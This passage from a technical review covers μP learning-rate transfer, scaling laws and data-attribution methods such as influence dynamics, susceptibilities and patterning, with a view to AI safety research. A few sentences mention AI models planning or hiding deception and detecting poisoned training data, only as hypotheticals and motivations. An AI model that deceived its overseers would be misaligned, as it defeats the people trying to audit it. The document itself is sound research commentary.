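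This is the central rule of the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it by working out how the settings must change with width for an infinitely wide network to keep learning while its signals stay finite. In the neural tangent kernel limit, which inspired TRAK, the network's internal features don't change during training. Under μP they change as much as possible without making the signals grow out of bounds, which is why it is called "maximal update".

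Other parts of the network need different rules. The embedding layer looks up one list of numbers for each token and doesn't sum across the width, so its learning rate can stay the same as the width grows. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) lists the full scheme for Adam beside a standard one. The table shows how each setting scales with width n.

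| Part of the network | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP | Variance of starting weights, standard | Variance of starting weights, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1/n | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Normalisation | 1/n | constant | – | – |

μP also changes attention, which compares pairs of vectors of length d by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The standard recipe divides the sum by √d, which is right for unrelated vectors. μP divides by d, because training tends to bring the vectors into line.

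With these rules, developers can find the best learning rate on a small model and rescale it for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues tested this on transformers. The best learning rate fell as width grew under the standard scheme but stayed nearly constant under μP. They then tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for its size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the pretraining. They stress that rescaling the learning rate isn't enough without the other rules.

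Many developers of openly documented language models have since used variants of μP. Some commercial models appear to use it too. Meta used an in-house technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP.

### Why it works is less clear

The derivation assumes that updates stay lined up with a layer's inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this in Llama-style transformers and found that μP's assumptions held only briefly at the start of training. A training batch usually contains far more tokens than a layer has units. Each token's gradient changes that token's output as the derivation describes, but it also disturbs the outputs for all the other tokens. If the tokens' gradients are unrelated, the disturbance is about √(B/n) times as large as the intended change,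 where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the layer's width. With the roughly one million tokens per batch that Kosson and colleagues used and a width of 2,048, this ratio is about 23.

After this early phase, models of different widths stay comparable mainly because of weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets its strength. Eventually this shrinking balances the growth caused by the updates, and the size of an update relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). If a developer divides η by 16 for a wider model and leaves λ unchanged, the wider model's relative updates end up four times smaller than the narrow model's. Multiplying λ by 16 as well makes them the same size.

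μP's own assumptions call for the smaller updates. In practice, learning rates transfer well only when developers raise λ to match. For the two models above, that would mean raising the weight decay from, say, 0.1 to 1.6 when lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0000625.

Kosson and colleagues conclude that, in long runs, μP's learning-rate rule mainly acts as an extra warm-up, a period of small steps at the start of training. An explicit exponential warm-up could sometimes replace the rule, but it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which μP helped mainly early in training, and the benefit lasted longer only when weight decay was adjusted.

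To find out which part of μP matters most, Kalra and Barkeshli trained models with all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and the standard scheme. Nearly all the benefit came from the embedding layer, and raising its learning rate was enough to make the standard scheme transfer about as well as μP. This doesn't show that the 1/n rule for hidden layers is unnecessary, because their standard scheme already includes it. Kalra and Barkeshli call the existing theory inadequate to explain why most of the other differences between the schemes contributed little. The theory takes the width to infinity while the number of training steps stays finite, but real runs have many more steps than units in a layer.

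They also point out that it isn't enough for the best learning rate to stay constant as the model grows. A small model gives only an estimate of that rate, so it also matters how much a small error in the estimate raises the loss at full size. They fit the loss as a function of width and learning rate, and calculated an exponent that is negative if errors matter less as the model grows. For μP it was −2.6. Weight decay made the loss easier to predict. But when the amount of training data grew along with the model, as it usually does, weight decay also made errors in the learning rate raise the loss more.

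Mathematical proofs of transfer lag well behind its use. According to *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026), theorists have proved that the best learning rate converges as width grows in deep linear networks, but longer training remains one of the major challenges. Tuning even a small model takes a lot of compute if it trains on the trillions of tokens that a large one will see. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) therefore found the best learning rate on shorter runs and extrapolated to longer ones. Learning rates also transferred across width in its mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network.

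### Adding layers

Making a network deeper is harder to correct for than making it wider. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. If the outputs of L layers are unrelated, their sum grows like √L, so dividing each output by √L keeps the total steady. If the outputs all point in the same direction, the sum grows like L, so each must be divided by L.

Theorists have worked out both limits, but Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which is more important. The choice affects behaviour, because transformers scaled in these two ways converge to qualitatively different solutions. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about whether learning rates transfer across depth at all. *u-μP* (2024), which refines μP, found that transfer was less reliable across depth than across the other dimensions it tested. It recommends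 using small models that differ from the target mainly in width, somewhat in batch size and training length, and as little as possible in depth. Safety researchers who compare ready-made models can rarely follow this advice, because families of open models usually grow in both width and depth.

### Changing the batch size

Larger models often train on larger batches, and the learning rate also has to change with the batch size. For plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling the batch size means the learning rate should double. The weights hardly move between two consecutive small steps, so both steps use nearly the same gradient, and one step of twice the length on the two batches combined ends up in almost the same place.

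For Adam, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs a rate twice as high. Averaging over B examples reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of √B. When noise makes up most of the gradient, Adam divides by roughly the size of that noise, so the useful part of each step already grows by a factor of √B. Raising the learning rate by the same factor makes each step B times as productive, which compensates for taking B times fewer steps.

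*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tests changes in batch size and width together. Cutting the batch size from 64 to 8 lowered the best learning rate from about 1.5 to between 0.5 and 0.7, and the shift was the same at widths of 256 and 1,024. The square-root rule predicts 0.53. The match may be partly luck, because every run had the same number of steps, so runs with larger batches used more data. Still, if the shift is the same at every width, researchers can retune for a new batch size on the small model.

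The rules don't say which batch size to choose. In a simple model that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018, the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss are

$$S = S_{\min}\Big(1+\frac{B_c}{B}\Big), \qquad E = E_{\min}\Big(1+\frac{B}{B_c}\Big)$$

The critical batch size, B_c, is the batch size at which training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Batches much larger than this waste compute, and much smaller ones waste time. *Let's Scale Step by Step* cites conflicting findings about B_c, one that it depends only on the amount of training data and another that it depends on the loss.

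Batch size also affects safety results directly. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, models fine-tuned on 100 examples were most harmful at batch sizes between 10 and 20. If researchers use different batch sizes for small and large models, perhaps to fit them into memory, they could mistake an effect of batch size for an effect of model size.

### How the learning rate steers training

A badly chosen learning rate can slow training down or make it unstable, and it can also lead the network to a different solution. Suppose the loss along some direction is hθ²/2, where h is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so θ jumps back and forth across the minimum and gets further away each time.

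Real networks reach this limit and stay there. When researchers train a network on the whole dataset at every step, the steepest curvature typically rises until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers around that value while the loss continues to fall. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues explain how in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). Let x be the distance the weights have swung along the steepest direction u, and S the curvature in that direction. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

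$$\nabla L(\theta + xu) \approx \nabla L(\theta) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\theta)$$

As x swings between positive and negative values, the middle term averages out. The last term doesn't, because x² is never negative. On average, then, the weights follow the path

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta) - \tfrac12\,\overline{x^2}\,\nabla S(\theta)$$

This "central flow" moves towards lower loss and lower curvature, and the swings become just large enough to hold S at 2/η. A higher learning rate lowers that limit, which favours flatter solutions. Cohen and colleagues found that central flows accurately predicted the long-term path of training in several networks.

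Two models in a safety comparison can therefore have the same loss and still differ because of their learning rates. However, central flows are far from describing how a language model trains. Calculating them is feasible only for small networks on small datasets. They are less accurate at large learning rates, and less accurate for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than for squared error. The best-tested version also assumes that every training step uses all the data.

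### Scaling laws and a trend that broke

Developers use scaling laws to predict how good a large model will be before they train it. They train several smaller models and fit a curve such as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where N is the number of weights and L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Theorists have tried to explain the exponent α by the dimension of the data, by power laws in the structure of the task, and by the way networks pack many features into few units, but for realistic models researchers still have to measure it.

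The fit depends on good tuning at every size. Suppose making a model ten times larger really halves its excess loss, L − L∞, from 1.0 to 0.5. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 0.125. If bad tuning adds 0.1 to the larger model's loss, the excess appears to fall only to 0.6, and the same extrapolation gives 0.22.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) applies the idea to safety. It measures the "burden" of keeping a model at a fixed safety level and fits it to aN^α, where N is the model's size. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model, so scaling helps. In a preregistered pilot on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, α was −0.05 for truthfulness, 0.48 for the models' stated attitudes and 0.89 for sycophancy, though Canale treats the sycophancy result as undetermined. The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, so if poor tuning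 doubled the largest model's measured burden, an exponent calculated from those two models would rise by 0.14. That would be enough to raise α for sycophancy above 1, which would mean that scaling hurts.

Scaling laws also hold only while methods stay the same. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend past February 2026 would have predicted a fall of 0.017 over the next nine months, while the new trend gives 0.117.

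This was a trend over time, so it combined the effects of compute, data and methods, any of which could have changed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the old line covers a period when the programme had stalled and the new one covers its catch-up, so neither is a good guide to 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code was small.

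Better methods can make a fitted law badly wrong even without a sudden break. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and newer model recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a law fitted in 2019 would have overestimated the compute needed in 2025 by a factor of about 44.

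Pachocki wants AI companies to agree not to train past a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later. According to OpenAI's figures, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company's models improved a great deal through post-training and learning to reason. A limit based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

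### Have safety researchers used these rules?

No well-known safety study has used μP to design or correct a comparison between model sizes, so its benefit to safety is still mostly potential. Researchers who have corrected claims about size have used ordinary control experiments. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), larger chat models seemed to resist learning harmful behaviour from reinforcement learning. The researchers then applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models of about seven billion weights, which had not been through safety training. These became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, so the protection had come from safety training and not from size alone.

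μP is easiest to use when researchers pretrain their own models at several widths, as some do to study data poisoning. Most safety studies instead fine-tune models that somebody else trained, and these often differ in depth, data and post-training as well as width. The calculation for a single Adam step still applies if researchers fine-tune all the weights, but the evidence that learning rates transfer comes mainly from pretraining.

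For fine-tuning, the simplest precaution is to try several learning rates at every model size and compare models that have learned the task equally well. The choice of settings can greatly affect how much a model forgets of the skills it already had. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), suitable settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting, including in a model with 14 billion weights. Trying five learning rates at each of five sizes would take 25 runs instead of five. That is practical for small models but much less so at 70 billion weights, where a reliable rule for fine-tuning would save the most computation.

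Even perfect tuning of a small model can't reveal a behaviour that appears only in larger models. For example, a small model that can't plan a deception won't carry one out at any learning rate.

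## Predicting which data matters at which stage of training

Scaling rules help researchers choose a learning rate, but not the training data or when to use it. Some researchers have tried to use singular learning theory to predict which data matters and when, starting from the stages of training that the local learning coefficient (LLC) revealed in small transformers. If a network learns in stages, an example that helps in one stage may have no effect in the next, or even do harm.

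### Why one score per example can mislead

An ordinary influence function gives each training example a single score, calculated from the finished model. TracIn instead adds up an example's effects over the whole training run. If an example lowers the loss on a query early in training and raises it by the same amount later, TracIn would give it a score near zero, and a developer would wrongly conclude that the example had never mattered.

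Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, worked out how influence should change during a transition. They used the Bayesian influence function, which depends on the covariance between two examples' losses across sampled weights. If the covariance is positive, training on one example helps with the other. During a transition, a Bayesian learner divides its belief between an old solution U and a new solution V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. The covariance is then

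$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \pi_U C_U + \pi_V C_V + \pi_U\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

where C_U and C_V are the covariances within each solution, and μ with subscripts i and U is the average loss on example i under solution U.

For example, suppose that switching from U to V lowers the loss on one example by 1 and raises the loss on another by 0.5, and that the covariance within each solution is 0.05. When the learner puts 99% probability on either solution, the total covariance is about 0.045, so the examples help each other. When the probability is evenly split, the difference between the solutions contributes 0.25 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.125 and the total is −0.075, so the examples interfere. Lee and colleagues therefore predicted that influence can change sign during training and can peak at transitions, especially for examples on which the two solutions disagree.

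### Testing the timing

The first test used a tiny linear network with 50 hidden units, which learned the features of eight living things. It learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" made the network better at "sparrow" while it was learning what animals have in common, but made it worse at "sparrow" once it began to separate mammals from birds.

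Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern over time. Lee and colleagues also removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different points. Removing it around pass 3,000 did the most harm to learning "cat", while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. These times coincided with the extremes of the influence curve. However, they plotted the curve using the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results, and a developer who couldn't retrain would have no such results to match.

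The stages in this network also have an explanation that needs no Bayesian learner. Andrew Saxe and colleagues had already solved its training exactly. The time it takes to learn a distinction to half strength is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{s}{g_0}-1\Big)$$

where s is how strongly the data support the distinction, g₀ is its strength in the untrained network, and τ sets the time scale. With g₀ at 0.001, a distinction with s = 2 takes about 1.9τ and one with s = 1 takes about 3.5τ. Lee and colleagues derived the changes in influence from this solution too, and the damped classical influence function also showed them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for measuring influence repeatedly during training, but weak evidence for singular learning theory in particular.

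In the language model Pythia-14M, opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training and later interfered with each other. The influence of repeated phrases on one another grew until about step 30,000 and then declined, which roughly matches other researchers' findings about the model's induction heads, the components that continue repeated patterns. Lee and colleagues then trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. Scores on the standard test for induction heads began to rise just before the influence did, so in this case measuring influence gave no earlier warning than the test.

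In their most useful experiment for planning, they trained a transformer with three million parameters for 15,000 steps, weighting repeated patterns four times as heavily during a different 500-step window in each run, and compared the results with a control run that had no extra weighting. The extra weight delayed or disrupted induction heads when applied in the first 1,500 steps and made little difference at step 2,000. At steps 4,000 and 5,000 it sped them up, and they formed as early as step 5,000 instead of around step 7,000. The helpful windows came when the influence curve was changing fastest in the direction that meant repeated patterns were helping one another.

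All the runs had the same starting weights and data order, which isolates the effect of timing but doesn't show how much the result depends on the seed. The influence curve came from the control run, so a researcher has to train the model once before knowing when to intervene in the next run. A small pilot run might give the order of the stages, because *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found the same phases in different language models. But the timing of the phases differed, and the intervention depends on timing.

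Other researchers have found, without using singular learning theory, that the influence of data depends on the stage of training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used 154 checkpoints from each of 18 Pythia variants to estimate which texts moved a model most strongly towards its final weights. Literature mattered more early in training, and science and mathematics mattered more later.

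### Which part of the network responds

Influence on a loss doesn't show where in the network a change happens. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Structural Inference* with susceptibilities, which measure how one component of the network responds to a small change in the data. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how a material responds to a magnetic field.

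Suppose a share h of the training data comes from a new source, such as legal text, and the rest stays as it was. Let φ_C be how much the loss on the original data rises when only the weights of component C vary. Its average over the local posterior is closely related to the component's LLC. The susceptibility is the rate at which that average changes as h rises from zero:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial\langle\varphi_C\rangle_h}{\partial h}\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi_C,\ \Delta L)$$

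Here ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. For a single token, ΔL is the loss on that token minus the average loss. The second equality follows from the same calculation that expresses influence as a covariance, so researchers can estimate χ without training on the new data.

In the simplest case, a component has one weight w, trained to 0. Let the average loss be w²/2 and the loss on one token be aw²/2. Without a pull towards the trained value, the local posterior has variance 1/(nβ), and the formula gives

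$$\chi = -\frac{a-1}{2(n\beta)^2}$$

If a is 3, the token depends on this weight three times as much as the average token does. More such tokens would constrain the weight more tightly, so χ is negative. If changing the weight makes the token easier to predict, a is below zero and χ is positive. Baker and colleagues therefore read a negative χ, relative to the average token, as a sign that the component supports a prediction, and a positive χ as a sign that the component suppresses it.

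They measured this for all 16 attention heads of a transformer with three million weights, using 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, and looked for the main patterns in the results. The largest pattern was almost the same for every head and mostly reflected where words begin and end. The second accounted for under 2% of the variation, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. It did so in each of the four training runs they examined.

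Earlier work had already identified these heads, so the result was a rediscovery. As a control, Baker and colleagues checked whether susceptibilities simply tracked the loss on each token or the damage from removing a head, and found very small correlations with both. They name sampling quality as the main limitation and say it is still poorly understood how the sampler's settings affect the estimates.

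### Clusters of similar responses

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, the model's heads should respond to them in similar ways. They measured the responses to 780,000 tokens and linked each token to those that produced the most similar responses. They then found 510 groups of tokens with many links within the group and few to tokens outside it.

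Many of the groups reflect how a token is used. An asterisk used for multiplication is in a different group from one used for italics, while "will", "must" and "should" share a group. In a random sample of 30 groups, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their tokens.

Gordon and colleagues compared the groups with features from sparse autoencoders, which find candidate concepts in a network's activations. A group matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens and mostly inactive on other groups' tokens. Of the 510 groups, 259 (50.8%) matched. They warn against reading too much into this figure, because several features can be active on one token, while each token belongs to at most one group. The features also came from a different model, Pythia-70M. The matches make it less likely that the groups are an artifact of the method, but they don't show which method finds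 more.

Gordon and colleagues found that the same groups held together in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, while random sets of tokens didn't. But when they searched the larger models afresh, they found only 241 to 358 groups. A larger model presumably responds to more patterns, so the method may be losing detail as models grow. The groups they describe concern grammar, code and mathematical notation, so this work is still a long way from detecting deception.

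### Running the calculation backwards

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will affect a network, researchers can also start from the effect they want and solve for the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, do this with two equations:

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{+}d\mu$$

The first equation gives the change in the network's measurements, dμ, caused by a small change in the data, dh. The second uses the pseudoinverse χ⁺ to find the smallest change in the data that would produce a desired dμ. For example, if a measurement responds to two kinds of text with strengths 3 and 4, the smallest change that raises it by 1 is 0.12 in the first kind and 0.16 in the second, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. If the strengths were 0.3 and 0.4, the changes would be ten times as large, and the equations, which assume small changes, might no longer hold.

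The first experiment used the same three-million-parameter architecture. Wang and Murfet took the pattern that Baker and colleagues had linked to the induction circuit and multiplied the weight of the matching tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. A multiplier of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Higher multipliers made them form sooner, and models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The reweighting also had side effects, including some change in how the models responded to numbers and parts of words.

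Most people would have guessed this result, since the selected tokens were mostly repeated phrases and induction heads continue repeated phrases. Lee and colleagues also sped up the formation of the same circuit by selecting repeated patterns with a simple rule. Nobody has directly compared the two selection methods, but susceptibilities may have added little here.

In the second, more impressive experiment, networks learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get a perfect training score either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. This is a small version of the problem that networks with the same training score can behave differently.

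Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks that another group had trained. Some of these networks checked nesting and others counted. When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower LLC, so Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. They then added more strings of these kinds and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

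| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More strings that are nested except for two extra closing brackets | More counting | 0.004 |
| More strings whose counts differ by two | More nesting | 0.497 |

After the first change, all 100 networks learned the counting solution. This is a real success for the prediction, because one could easily have guessed that near misses would teach a network to check nesting more carefully. The second change also worked in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason. It was supposed to raise the LLC of counting, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered that of nesting more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for the linear equation, which is plausible because it replaced about a third of the original training strings.

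A developer who knew about the two rules could also have added a few correctly labeled strings like "))((" to the training data. Patterning has the advantage of not needing such strings in training. But Wang and Murfet had used them to tell which networks counted parentheses and which checked their nesting, and they needed networks of both kinds to measure the difference.

### A reward model with nine billion weights

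In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to post-training. Reward models score a language model's answers, and they tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted ones. The team trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then measured how giving each pair more weight would affect the model's losses on RM-Bench, a benchmark for this bias. On the benchmark's easy questions, the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted. On the hard questions, the worse answer has these features, and on the normal questions, both answers have the same style.

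They calculated weights that should make the model worse on the easy questions and better on the hard ones, then retrained it. In a second version, they set separate targets for five kinds of question at each level of difficulty. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
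| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The original model did worse than chance on the hard questions, and patterning corrected this. With three targets, the loss on easy questions almost exactly offset the gain on hard ones, and accuracy fell slightly when the styles matched. The model relied less on style but was no better at judging content. RM-Bench also supplied the targets, so its scores overstate how well the method works. On RewardBench 2, which didn't supply them, both versions did worse than ordinary training.

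The closest published competitor, SteerRM, uses sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining. Its main configuration gained 10.3 points on the hard questions and 1.6 overall. These gains are nearly the same as those from patterning with 15 targets, though SteerRM was tested on a different model.

The version with three targets had a safety side effect, a collapse in accuracy on prompts about sensitive subjects that a model should answer. Because patterning gives every training pair its own weight, the team could trace much of the collapse to a small group of pairs, and an ablation confirmed this. They used this diagnosis to design the version with 15 targets. The pair weights calculated on the nine-billion-parameter model also worked on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B.

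### Compared with simply trying different data

A researcher could instead train models on many data mixtures and keep the best one. None of these experiments shows that the theory beats such a sweep. Lee and colleagues' timing experiment was a small sweep, and testing the same windows would have revealed the best one without calculating influence. For the induction experiment, computing Wang and Murfet's susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, while training the model took the equivalent of about 15 million. With the same compute, they could have trained roughly 500 models on different mixtures.

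They expect scoring to take less compute relative to training as models grow, because training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed to score a fixed number of tokens grows only in proportion to it. But larger models also train on more tokens, so if every token needs a score, the ratio stays about the same. They suggest training a separate model to predict the scores. The transfer between Gemma models suggests that calculating the weights on a small model and using them on a large one could also save compute.

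Most of the predictions came before the experiments. Wang and Murfet chose their data from measurements of existing models and then trained new ones, which is a fairer test than finding a bend in an LLC curve and then looking for an explanation. Lee and colleagues say they expected extra weight to help in the timing experiment when influence was strongly favourable, but they then explained the results partly by how fast the influence was changing.

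Susceptibilities are less suited to predicting when to intervene. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that they describe an average over weights near one checkpoint and involve no further training. All the patterning experiments changed the data from the start of a run. Adjusting the data as a network develops, which Wang and Murfet see as the method's main promise, remains future work.

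Nobody has yet used these methods to prevent a dangerous behaviour or tested them on a frontier model. Wang and Murfet suggest using patterning to make undesirable solutions more complex or to require that no component responds to deceptive patterns in the data, but they call these applications prospective. Researchers can fix some post-training problems with less theory. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced unintended behaviours to particular patterns in the Tulu 3 data and confirmed the causes by removing data.

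Patterning also requires a way to measure whatever it is supposed to change. In the bracket task, the measurement came from networks already known to use each rule, and for the reward model it came from a benchmark that exposed the bias. A developer worried about hidden deception would have no such measurement unless someone had already found a way to detect the deception.

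## Whether experiments alone could have produced the same tools more cheaply

Wang and Murfet used as much compute to calculate susceptibilities on one small transformer as it would have taken to train about 500 transformers of the same size on different data and pick the best. Most by-products of deep learning theory raise a similar doubt about whether the theory was needed, because even a tool that works well is a poor argument for theory if engineers would have found it anyway by trying things.

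### Three grades of credit

The strongest claim for a theory is that nobody could have found the tool without it. A weaker claim is that people found the tool sooner because of the theory. If a tool appeared in 2022 and would otherwise have appeared in 2024, the theory contributed only those two extra years of use. The weakest claim is that the theory explained the tool afterwards, which can still help people use it properly.

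The table shows the results of this test. Singular learning theory counts as deep learning theory here, but the older statistics that researchers borrowed for neural networks doesn't. The grades are guesses about what would have happened without the theory, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| By-product | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, EK-FAC, MAGIC | Afterwards | The formula comes from 1970s statistics; theorists later worked out what it means for networks |
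| TRAK | Sooner | The neural tangent kernel suggested treating a network as linear, but an engineer could have tried that as a rough approximation |
| Local learning coefficient (LLC) | Needed | Its definition and estimator come from singular learning theory, though a 1992 count of curved directions gives similar values close to the trained weights |
| Bayesian influence function and the anomaly detector | Sooner | Statisticians had the covariance formula by 1996; work on the LLC supplied the local version and the software |
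| Susceptibilities and patterning | Needed | The calculation relies on the local posterior, though a sweep might have found equally good data |
| μP | Sooner | Engineers already lowered learning rates for larger models, and toy models give many of the rules |
| Scaling laws | Afterwards | Researchers measured them first and still can't derive the exponents for realistic models |
| GradSentry, representation gradient tracing | None | Their inventors worked from observed patterns and from experiments on steering models |

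The tools that most clearly needed the theory have done the least for safety so far, and the methods that were best at finding poisoned data were developed without it. This is partly because researchers have only had a practical way to estimate the LLC since 2023.

### Chan's case against the theory

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who posts as LawrenceC, set out the sceptical view in *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues. Chan thinks they argue well that some theory of deep learning will exist, but less well that it will be broad or useful. In Chan's view, learning mechanics has so far mostly led to more work in learning mechanics, which explains facts that experimenters already knew. The engineers Chan spoke to said that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language models. Chan adds that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify which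 algorithm a particular network has learned, so it couldn't be used to audit one rigorously.

Chan allows one exception, rules such as μP for scaling hyperparameters, but argues that people could have found these by experiment or from simple toy models. The settings OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020 give some support to the claim about experiment. The largest version was 16 times as wide as the smallest and used a tenth of its learning rate, while μP's rule for hidden layers would give a sixteenth. The two versions also differed in depth and batch size, so the near match may be partly luck.

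Those settings had no separate rule for each kind of layer. Kalra and Barkeshli later found that nearly all of μP's advantage over a standard scheme came from the learning rate of the embedding layer. An engineer could have found this by trying, say, five learning rates for each of four kinds of layer at three widths, which takes 60 small training runs. That is little compute, but somebody first had to suspect that different layers need different rules.

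Chan's other example is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic studied this in tiny networks that had to represent many features in a narrow layer. They found that the overlap causes little confusion when features are rarely active at the same time. This suggested that a much wider layer, with only a few units active at once, could separate the features again, which is what a sparse autoencoder tries to do. According to Chan, at least one frontier lab uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. The work on tiny networks needed far less mathematics than the calculations behind μP, and a more mathematical line of work on superposition contributed nothing to the development of sparse autoencoders.

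This example is good evidence against elaborate theory but weaker evidence for doing without theory, because a solvable toy model of how networks store features is itself a small piece of theory. Simon and colleagues include solvable toy settings in the field they describe. The example mostly shows that simple mathematics tied closely to experiments can produce useful results sooner than general theorems.

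### Chan's partial retraction

Three days later Chan took some of this back in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, and then learned how much earlier work it built on.

Part of that work concerned what happens to a very wide network when its output is a scaled sum over N hidden units. Suppose the network multiplies the sum by N⁻ᵃ, and training needs to change the output by about 1. If every unit's contribution shifts by δ in the same direction, then

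$$N\cdot N^{-a}\,\delta \approx 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \approx N^{a-1}$$

The neural tangent kernel corresponds to a = 1/2. With 10,000 units, each one shifts by only 0.01, and the shift vanishes as the width grows, so the network never learns new features. Real networks do learn features, and small ones have outperformed their own tangent kernels. In 2018 several groups worked out the alternative, a = 1, which they called mean-field theory. Each unit then shifts by about 1 at any width, so features can change. Their results covered only two-layer networks. A separate team at Google Brain had studied how signals pass through deep networks before training. Yang, who collaborated with some of its members, extended this work into a general framework that led to μP.

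Chan now credits this tradition with cumulative progress and with predictions that held up in practice. That makes it more plausible that theory led to μP sooner, though people might still have found it without theory. Chan still doubts that any theory explains why trained networks generalise or which features they learn, and agrees in the comments that μP by itself has little relevance to safety. In this argument, μP is a counterexample to the claim that theory never produces anything practical.

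### Do failed theories show where to look?

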